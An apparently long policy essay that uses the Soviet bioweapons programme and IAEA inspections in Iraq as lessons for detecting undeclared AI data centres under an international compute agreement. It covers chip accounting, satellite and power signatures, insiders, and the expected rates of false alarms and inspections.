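The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. They may still grow dangerous microbes for peaceful reasons, such as testing a vaccine, as long as the types and quantities suit that purpose. Whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can therefore depend on what its staff intend to do with their results. The convention has no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

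Soviet scientists had worked on these weapons since the 1920s. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a massive expansion that began at about the time of the convention. Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that in the older work, scientists selected the most virulent and hardy strains and tried to obtain antibiotic-resistant ones. Genetic engineering later let them build resistance to several antibiotics into one strain. They also made bacteria that produced peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins), which gave the bacteria entirely new harmful properties.

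Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five major military research institutes, three pilot plants and five production plants that could serve civilian or military purposes. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, FAS reports. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the whole programme, including the ministries and other agencies involved, at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

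The civilian label hid the programme's purpose and probably also made it easier to equip and staff, since an organisation that is supposed to make medicines can buy fermenters and hire microbiologists without attracting much attention.

Biopreparat's institutes were still at work in 1988, when Moscow let American engineers measure a Soviet nuclear explosion.

The convention may even have left Western governments less prepared. Although it had no means of verification, officials in Britain and the United States felt they could now spend much less on biological defence. Britain moved its military microbiology establishment to the civilian health service. A signed treaty alone was enough to create this false reassurance, and joint research could create it too.

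Western intelligence agencies had satellites and intercepted messages, but they badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official better known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and added many details. A fermenter for vaccines looks the same from above as one for weapons, so the agencies needed someone who knew what the staff were doing. Insiders could help find secret AI projects for the same reason.

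Foreign contact may have helped a little, since Pasechnik defected during a work trip to Paris. But his hosts there had not noticed anything wrong with his institute before he told them.

### The visits of 1992 to 1994

Mikhail Gorbachev tried to end the biological weapons programme before the Soviet Union collapsed, but the American and British governments never got clear evidence that he had succeeded (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012, *The Soviet biological weapons program*). On 10 and 11 September 1992, officials from both countries met Russian officials in Moscow and agreed on what became known as the Trilateral Statement.

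Russia said that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30%, and that it would let the other two countries check. FAS reports that a senior American official described a "blanket invitation" to facilities of concern, with access to the entire site and the right to take samples, interview staff and make recordings. On paper, these rights were stronger than those nuclear inspectors had in most countries. A working group would consider similar terms for visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", according to the announcement, which FAS reproduces.

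The three governments also planned to look for equipment or spare capacity that did not fit a plant's stated purpose, according to the text at FAS. As an invented example, suppose a plant says it makes 10 million doses of vaccine a year and needs one millilitre of culture for each, or 10,000 litres in total. If its fermenters can produce 50,000 litres, the visitors should ask what the extra capacity is for. The manager might have a good answer, such as keeping it in reserve for an epidemic, so the mismatch would only be a reason to press harder.

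British ministers later gave Parliament different accounts of the visits. In April 1994, a minister listed trips to five non-military sites in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (1994). In 1999, another minister listed visits to four facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). The second minister may have left out the first trip, but that would not explain the change from September to October. Neither minister mentioned a visit to a military site, and the 1999 answer includes no visits at all after January 1994, the arrangement having stalled within about sixteen months.

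The two sides had disagreed from the beginning about what reciprocity meant. The United States would accept Russian visits to American civilian laboratories only if the first American visits to Russia went well. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quotes an American official who dismissed a reciprocal gesture on the grounds that Russia had to deal with "a 20-year Soviet violation" and the United States had complied with the convention throughout.

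The official was right about who had cheated, but Russian officers had little reason to open their most secret laboratories to a rival that would decide afterwards whether to open its own. Their government had been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949. Leitenberg testified that all the accusations were fabrications, but Russian officials who had grown up with them may have believed some, and those who did not could still use them as an excuse to keep the laboratories closed. American drug companies also had trade secrets they would not want Russian experts to see.

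The arrangement probably offered Russia too little, or benefited the wrong people. The statement provided for talks on joint biological defence work and on investment in converting weapons plants. Civilian institutes short of money might value both, as they valued the grants that Western governments were starting to offer weapons scientists. The officers who controlled the closed sites would mostly have lost by opening them.

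Secrecy made it easier to let the visits lapse. The agreement required the governments to keep the information they exchanged confidential, so in April 1994 a British defence minister told Parliament that he could not reveal what they had learned, according to Hansard. Confidential visits are easier for a host to accept, but other countries could not judge the results, and Russia faced less public pressure to continue. In 2012, FAS reported that outsiders still could not enter the programme's most important facilities.

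Members of the convention later tried to add inspections that would apply to all of them. Under their mandate, the measures had to be reliable, cheap and as unintrusive as possible, which was hard to achieve all at once. Dando and Whitby (2025) recount how the negotiations failed in 2001, when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that the traditional approach to verifying other weapons was "not a workable structure for biological weapons".

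The Soviet case gives his argument some support, because inspectors could have toured a Biopreparat vaccine plant and seen only vaccine production. It also suggests that his government was giving up a useful check on secret work. Under inspection, the programme would have had to prepare thousands of its 65,000 people to lie consistently to visitors, year after year, and Pasechnik could have talked to inspectors without leaving the country.

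### Iraq's undeclared enrichment

By joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had agreed to put all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, about 20 miles south of Baghdad. They accounted for nuclear material, as Argentina and Brazil later did in each other's plants, and found no sign of a large weapons programme.

In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraq then turned to enrichment and obtained the technology largely without other countries noticing, as Miller explains in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). The CIA was focused on reactors. In 1983 it found no identifiable weapons programme, and thought Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign country soon supplied a large reactor.

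Iraq put much of its effort into electromagnetic isotope separation, which American engineers had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. Machines give uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerate them and send them through a magnetic field, which bends their paths into circles. The radius of each circle is

r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

where m is the atom's mass, q its charge, V the accelerating voltage and B the strength of the field. Everything except the mass is the same for every atom, so uranium-238 follows a circle √(238/235), or 1.0064, times as wide as uranium-235. If the lighter atoms travel half a circle with a radius of one metre, the heavier ones land about 1.3 centimetres further away. Two collectors side by side can catch them separately. The process is slow and takes a great deal of electricity, but a country can build the machines without buying the centrifuges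 that exporters watch.

The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes numerous buildings at Tuwaitha for research on this method and on gaseous diffusion. The inspectors were thus visiting the site where scientists were secretly developing enrichment, but they had no routine right to enter the other buildings. Iraq built the production plants elsewhere, at Tarmiya and Sharqat.

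The IAEA's agreements allowed "special inspections" outside a country's declared sites if the agency had reason to believe that the country was hiding something. But some governments only began to suggest using them more in 1990, at a treaty conference. The agency was also unlikely to find a reason for suspicion by counting the material that Iraq had chosen to declare.

Iraq lost that control over access when it lost the Gulf War. The Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear programme and admit inspectors. According to FAS, Iraq's first list, dated 27 April 1991, covered only nuclear material that it had declared before the war. The list included 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. It left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, the weapons sites at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa, and larger amounts of uranium that Iraq had acquired or produced in secret.

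The IAEA's first team had 35 people, according to agency staff writing in 1992. It included specialists in enrichment and weapons as well as ordinary inspectors. The five official nuclear powers nominated such experts for the Iraq teams, according to a 1992 article in a magazine of the American Institute of Physics, co-written by a deputy leader of the inspections. People who had designed bombs could recognise equipment that meant little to someone trained to audit reactor fuel.

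On the second inspection, the team visited an army barracks that member states had identified from overhead images. Iraqi staff obstructed the inspectors and removed equipment after the chief inspector ordered them to leave everything in place. Team members photographed what they could. The team concluded from this and other evidence that Iraq had been running an undeclared electromagnetic enrichment programme, as the IAEA reported in 1991. On 7 July, after a visit by the agency's director general, Iraq admitted to work on several enrichment methods but said it was all peaceful.

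Even then, inspectors with almost unlimited rights missed an important site. Iraq had told them that it developed its centrifuges at Tuwaitha. In 1995 Iraq confirmed the IAEA's long-held belief that the work had taken place at an engineering centre in Rashdiya, a northern suburb of Baghdad.

Iraq also admitted in 1995 that it had planned to extract the uranium from reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting, and to turn it into metal by April 1991. The work was already behind schedule when air raids stopped it in the second half of January. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but by then a country working quickly might have needed only a few more months to make a weapon. Regular accounting deters diversion best when the interval between visits is shorter than the time it takes to make a weapon.

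According to a summary of the inspectors' findings in the Acronym Institute's collection of disarmament documents, Iraq was at or close to success with electromagnetic enrichment and single centrifuges, but had produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own processes. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports that the enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. The invasion of Kuwait had little to do with the enrichment plants, but without it Iraq might well have produced those amounts before anyone found the plants.

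### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which countries can accept on top of their existing inspections. Its main purpose is to help the agency find undeclared nuclear work.

A country that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare much more than its stocks of nuclear material. It also reports uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, and it describes every building on its nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency can compare these declarations with trade records, satellite images and scientific papers. If a country reports no enrichment research but its factories make centrifuge parts, inspectors can ask it to explain the discrepancy.

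Inspectors can also go to more places. During a visit to a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other building there, normally with two hours' notice. Most other visits need 24 hours' notice. At Tuwaitha, this would have let them into the enrichment laboratories. They could also have wiped surfaces with cotton cloths and sent the cloths to a laboratory that can measure the uranium in a single speck of dust. Enriched uranium leaves particles with a higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium, and these are hard to clean away completely.

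Tarmiya would still have been a difficult case. Outside declared locations, the agency can ask to take environmental samples at any place it names, but a country that cannot grant access may offer a nearby place or another solution. The agency also has to choose the place, so it depends heavily on satellite images and on intelligence from governments with their own interests. Countries can protect commercial secrets by limiting what inspectors see, which is a modest way to balance transparency against security.

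Countries are free to refuse the Protocol, as Argentina and Brazil have done. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA both promotes nuclear power and guards against its misuse, and that this conflict sometimes slows its adoption of new tools. Governments also disagree, he writes, about how to respond to a country that may have broken the rules, and without a response, better detection does little to deter violations.

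### Does peaceful help feed weapons programmes?

Inspections cannot remove the knowledge a country has gained. A physicist who trains on a peaceful foreign reactor can later work on a bomb. Political scientists have tried to measure how often this kind of help contributes to weapons programmes.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He argues that peaceful help makes a later weapons programme cheaper, so a government that feels threatened is more tempted to start one.

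Signed agreements are a rough measure of how much nuclear help countries received. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal, and he replied there. Kroenig's research focuses on a much narrower group of cases, in which six countries gave twelve others bomb designs, weapons-usable material or help with enrichment or plutonium plants. If Fuhrmann is right, almost no nuclear cooperation is free of risk, but if most of the danger comes from transfers like these, governments can do a lot of other work together fairly safely.

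Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied help from the IAEA itself. Besides inspecting, the agency runs projects in poorer countries, on subjects from cancer treatment to uranium mining. Brown and Kaplow counted each country's active projects on uranium fuel and reactors in every year from 1972 to 2000. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the number of projects was related to the odds that the country had a weapons programme that year, allowing for industrial capacity, military disputes, rivals with nuclear weapons and other influences.

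For a typical country, an increase from the average of 0.7 such projects to 4.1 raised the estimated chance of having a weapons programme more than fivefold, from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, a similar increase raised the chance by 12 percentage points. When Brown and Kaplow included the agency's projects, agreements between individual countries no longer had a statistically clear effect, which casts some doubt on Fuhrmann's finding for these later years.

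A former inspector said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help. Weak vetting may be one reason. American officials flagged 1,565 projects for possible risk between 1998 and 2006, and only 3% came with a description longer than a title.

The hardest problem for both studies is that governments that want a bomb have more reason to ask for help. Imagine 100 countries, of which ten secretly want nuclear weapons. Eight of those ten ask for help and get it, as do 18 of the other 90. Suppose that half the countries wanting a bomb start a programme whether or not they get help, and none of the others do. Then four of the 26 countries with help start one, or 15%, compared with one of the 74 without help, or 1.4%. Countries with help are about eleven times as likely to start a programme, even though the help had no effect.

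Brown and Kaplow used timing to try to separate the two explanations. They found more fuel and reactor projects up to three years before countries started weapons programmes, though the evidence for the three-year gap was weaker. This fits the idea that help encourages countries to start. They found no such increase before decisions to continue existing programmes, where governments may simply have been seeking useful help. The test is sensible but inconclusive, because a government may want a bomb for years before historians can date the start of its programme. Brown and Kaplow also suggest treating requests for this kind of help as a warning sign, so that the agency would get some benefit from the same selection effect.

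Miller studied power reactors instead of agreements or projects, and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. These rates reflect only about four programmes in the first group and eleven in the second, so reclassifying one country would change them considerably. When he allowed for wealth and industry, countries with reactors had 40% higher odds of seeking a bomb, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

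He thinks two political effects offset the technical help. A country with a power programme attracts more attention from foreign intelligence, and it has more to lose by cheating, because suppliers can cut off its imported fuel and equipment. A government can avoid both effects by building secret plants without a power programme, as Iraq did.

Miller deliberately left out research reactors and general training, so his results do not refute Fuhrmann's claims about those. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation can often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, foreign contacts could help the country's best scientists find jobs abroad. His main case is Yugoslavia, which explored nuclear weapons but never built any.

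Together, the studies give more reason to worry about help with particular skills, such as processing uranium, than about scientific contact in general. All of them rest on a small number of weapons programmes, and historians are most likely to get the starting dates wrong for programmes run by the most secretive governments.

### Where each arrangement failed

No outsider had a right to inspect the Soviet biological programme until 1992, and the right Western experts gained then did not get them into the military laboratories. In Iraq, inspectors had a right to look more widely but for ten years went only to sites the government had declared. A challenge inspection, made at short notice at an undeclared site, might have helped in either country, but inspectors would still have needed to know where to go. Those leads came from defectors in the Soviet case and partly from overhead images in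 Iraq, not from scientists or inspectors already working with the host.

If the former inspector was right, Pakistan's uranium is the clearest example of help that strengthened a weapons programme. More access would not have prevented this, because the agency already knew about the projects and had approved them. It could only have prevented it by choosing different projects. Partners in a joint research programme also have to choose projects before the first visit, and ending the partnership later would not undo the effects of that choice.

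## Finding undeclared AI data centres

Inspectors looking for an undeclared AI data centre would need to know where to go, as inspectors did in the Soviet Union and Iraq. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small such a site could be before the known ways of finding it stop working. They conclude that searchers would probably find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (10,000 H100-equivalents) if nobody was trying to hide it, but could easily miss one with a tenth of that computing power.

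### Why hidden chips are the hardest to control

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcing a limit on AI computing into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting all new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that a state has not declared.

Monitored chips are in known buildings, so inspectors can check what the chips are running and, if the checks fail, cut off the power. A stricter limit brings more buildings under inspection and costs more, but inspectors can use the same methods.

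The supply of new chips depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The parties could register every chip at the factory, track it to a monitored facility, and halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

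The rival states would also have to make sure that installed chips were not moved. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips and leave security cameras behind. In future, a chip might also be able to prove roughly where it is. Servers in several known places would send it a message and time its reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 km from the server. But anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine and move the chip, so this method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

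Undeclared chips are harder to find under a stricter limit, because smaller sites give off less heat and look more like the buildings around them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. If the parties can track all new chips, they only have to search for those made before the agreement began. Any hidden stock could then not grow, and its chips would age.

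The first two tasks may be harder than they sound. Koopmanschap and Barten assume somebody does them properly, and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Some AI chips come from Chinese companies such as Huawei, and a government that wanted a secret stock could divert chips from a domestic factory before anyone registered them. Tracking would work only if foreign inspectors could enter those factories too.

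### Counting the world's AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips might be hidden by subtracting those with known owners from the number produced. They use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to build AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents, Epoch's usual unit), Epoch could trace 15.7 million to specific owners and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

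Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. This figure is a judgement about what further work would find, and they use it as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million chips would be enough for ten sites of 100,000, but it is only 5% of the total, so those chips may not exist if Epoch has overestimated production by that much. Nuclear inspectors in Argentina and Brazil have the same problem with missing uranium.

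The data behind these figures were not designed for arms control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and tracks chip ownership rather than use. Most frontier developers rent their computing power, so a list of owners would not show who was training a model. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Public companies disclose much about their spending, but military laboratories do not. Manufacturers' serial numbers and sales records would give the parties a much better account of the chips, especially those made after the agreement began.

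Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had placed about 15% of the chips in identified facilities. This figure dates from late 2025, when Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then in existence. By September 2026, Epoch's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. That is fast progress for a group working from public sources, but it has still not located more than half of the total.

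Smuggling makes sales records less reliable, because a record that correctly names a buyer in a third country may not show where the chips went next. Smugglers already bring restricted American chips into China. Investigators can uncover smuggling routes by following shipments through resellers, shell companies and customs documents, but the number of chips they find depends on how hard they look, so it is a poor guide to the total. Smuggled chips do not by themselves show that a state has a secret programme, since they may go to commercial customers who could not buy them legally. If an agreement required all frontier chips to be in monitored facilities, investigators would no longer need to establish what a smuggled chip was for.

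*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI development through an American-Chinese deal, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, a competent effort could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips out of Koopmanschap and Barten's total. The forecasters' own median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because they were considering a future with many more chips. They say that members of the team had different intuitions and that they remain very uncertain.

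### What a hidden site could do

The time a training run takes is the total computing it needs divided by the number of chips times the useful speed of each. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed at a common level of precision, a site of 10,000 chips does 4 × 10^18. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the site could do that much computing in 5 million seconds, or about two months.

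| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 16 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 19 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |

According to Epoch AI's *Model counts*, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. The last column is for a training run five times that threshold, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A site of 10,000 chips would need four years for such a run, and the result would probably be out of date by then. A site of 100,000 chips could do it in about five months, but would be much easier to find.

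The 10^24 column uses the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A hundred chips in a shipping container could exceed it in less than ten months. The 16 H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored would need about five years. The 16-chip threshold is apparently low in order to make cheating slow, but it also means that searchers have to find very small sites. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set strict limits on training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to exceed the highest limit.

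These times get shorter as training methods improve. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a task that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

Researchers disagree about the rate of improvement. In the research behind the threefold estimate, the time for the required computing to halve ranges from about 5 to 14 months, which is a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. At those rates, going from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take between about 17 months and four years. The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about how much a chip shortage would slow AI research comes from uncertainty about the current rate. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing would make progress six times slower in a period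 when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

Better chips would also make hidden sites smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a data centre in Nebraska has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts (MW), or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch expects this to reach almost 2,300 per megawatt in 2028. At that efficiency, 11,000 H100-equivalents would need about 5 MW instead of the 13 MW or so they would need with today's chips, and satellites would be less likely to spot the site. Keeping new chips away from hidden sites would therefore make those sites easier to find.

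### What satellites can see

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling towers or chillers, but only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. A row of towers beside a building that small would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

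A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and would not look unusual in a satellite image.

The estimate that satellite detection becomes unreliable below around 10 MW rests on a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his classifier, a program that recognises data centres, found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. A better program might also detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

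A data centre's power draw gives only an approximate count of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 10,000 H100s, rated at 700 watts each, would need about 14 MW.

American and Soviet scientists jointly calibrated their seismic methods in 1988. The United States and China could similarly give each other the locations and power consumption of some small declared data centres, particularly those between 3 and 10 MW, and test whether their detection programs could recognise them. Each country would learn how far to trust its own satellites. Each might also learn how to design a site that the other's program would miss, so both would have to keep some of their methods secret.

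Satellites are better at checking known data centres than at finding undeclared ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

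The same study reports that Epoch estimated from the visible cooling equipment that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis could draw 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW. This estimate is good enough to tell a very large data centre from a medium-sized one, but not to verify a precise limit. In a local dispute over the site, photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permission for 15, according to the study. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. A foreign government would have trouble taking such photographs over a closed country, because aircraft need permission to fly there.

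The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million at list prices. A great power could afford that or use its own satellites, but analysts or programs would still have to sort through millions of buildings.

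Epoch AI says it usually first learns of a site from existing databases, companies that track construction or newspaper reports. While its researchers were looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch told 404 Media, for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Most of the sites in its database are still in the United States. Someone in Beijing can look up American building permits, but there is far less information to help an American find a Chinese military site.

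Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mining company's large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covered about 3.5 metres. SatVu (2025) said the image revealed near-real-time activity in the cooling systems and electrical equipment. Heat from a building shows that something inside is using a lot of power, but analysts would need other evidence to tell AI training from bitcoin mining.

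### Electricity, money and other traces

Electricity records can help identify a data centre whatever the building looks like. A data centre tends to draw nearly the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less when they are closed. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, the largest drawing up to 500 MW.

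Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim, which estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Pilz and Heim warned that they had probably missed some, including in China. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about 0.1 MW, and the United States has millions of commercial electricity customers of roughly that size.

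Getting the records is the larger problem. A foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation, and a state hiding a data centre could forbid the utility to cooperate or generate the power itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could fairly easily conceal a site of any size from this kind of monitoring.

Other sensors help mainly after searchers have identified a suspected site. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even when the machinery is underground, but someone has to place them nearby. Spies who intercept internet traffic would miss most of the data exchanged during a training run, because the chips communicate over the site's internal network. Wasil and colleagues sort such methods by how much the suspected state must cooperate or accept rules about its hardware. The need for cooperation matters more for hidden sites than for declared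 ones, because a state hiding a site has reason to withhold its help.

Financial records can reveal a purchase before anyone builds the site. The Omaha data centre cost an estimated $9 billion, or about $45,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost around $450 million, and one with 100,000 would cost around $4.5 billion. A private company would have trouble explaining a missing $450 million to its auditors, but a large government could probably hide that much in a secret military budget.

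*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining many kinds of records to look for signs that someone is preparing a large training run. The idea comes from banks' checks against money laundering. One company may have an ordinary reason to buy industrial chillers, and another may have an ordinary reason to order a large electrical connection. But if both have the same owner as a third company that has bought AI chips, investigators have a reason to look further.

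Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers in the United States who keep projects secret for as long as possible and use holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. These developers are probably worried about competitors and land prices, so hiding the owner of a data centre is weak evidence of a secret state programme.

### Insiders

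The more people it takes to build and run a hidden site, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government or a journalist, and each decides independently. With 50 workers, the chance that at least one tells within a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 500, it is more than 99%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the chance can be much smaller than 1%. It employed up to 65,000 people, and about 17 years passed between the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and Pasechnik's defection in 1989. Assuming the programme was at full size throughout, that is one defector of his importance in about 1.1 million person-years. At the same rate, a hidden AI site with 500 staff would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing such a person in a given year.

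The Soviet comparison may be too pessimistic. Most Soviet scientists could not travel freely or contact foreigners, whereas many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad. Scher and Thiergart also note that whistleblower programmes and interviews can check a wide range of claims, including those about chip production. An agreement could require states to protect people who report violations, or at least let inspectors interview them without an official in the room. However, a government willing to hide a data centre might still threaten the families of people who speak to inspectors or report violations.

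Several proposals call for monitoring where AI researchers work, which would add to what colleagues on a joint project might notice. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this evidence also gets weaker as sites shrink, because a small site needs fewer people and attracts less attention. Coding agents could further reduce the number of people needed.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. According to the article, technical spying will become cheap and widely available but will face more disinformation and noise, and electronic communications may be less secure. If so, a state might fill the public record with plausible false leads, and a person who had been inside a suspected data centre would be more useful than many more images of it.

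### False alarms and the need to look inside

Even a good search would mostly flag ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that might be large enough to hold a secret AI site, and five of them actually hold one. A program examines satellite images of all 10,000 and flags 90% of the secret sites and 2% of the ordinary buildings. On average, it flags 4.5 secret sites and about 200 ordinary buildings, so only about one in 45 flagged buildings is a secret site.

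Analysts could then check the flagged buildings against other evidence, such as thermal images and purchase records. Suppose this second check keeps 90% of the secret sites and only 5% of the ordinary buildings. About four secret sites and ten ordinary buildings would remain, so if the rival accused the country of cheating at any one of them, it would still be wrong about 70% of the time.

More remote checks may not help much, because one innocent explanation can account for several results. A chemical plant, for example, also has large cooling towers, gives off heat and uses power all night. A state hiding an AI site would choose a place where these signs seemed normal, so the site might go undetected by every check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

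The 14 cases need to be checked on site, and challenge inspections could settle most of them. The host would probably allow only a limited number, so suppose the agreement permits seven a year. The inspectors would then expect to find two of the five secret sites in a year. Each secret site would have about a 40% chance of being found, allowing for the possibility that the earlier checks had missed it.

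Under the illustrative figures for a joint American-Chinese laboratory, deterring cheating would require a 25% chance of detection if the laboratory stayed clearly ahead, or 53% if a cheat could build on the shared model. A 40% chance would therefore be enough only in the first case. With 14 inspections, the chance would rise to 81%, which would be enough in both.

States can find it hard to agree on the number of inspections. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, each side's number in the 1963 nuclear test ban talks reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty its government could accept, and neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

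AI inspectors might have an easier task than nuclear inspectors in one respect. They would need to establish whether a building held many AI chips, and could often do so by checking its power supply and cooling and walking through the main rooms, without touching a computer. The host could cover documents and screens or move its own secrets out of view, but this would take some time, and a state hiding a data centre would ask for the same delay. It would be difficult to move 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment in a day, but a lorry could take away a container holding a hundred chips.

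## Checking what declared AI data centres are used for

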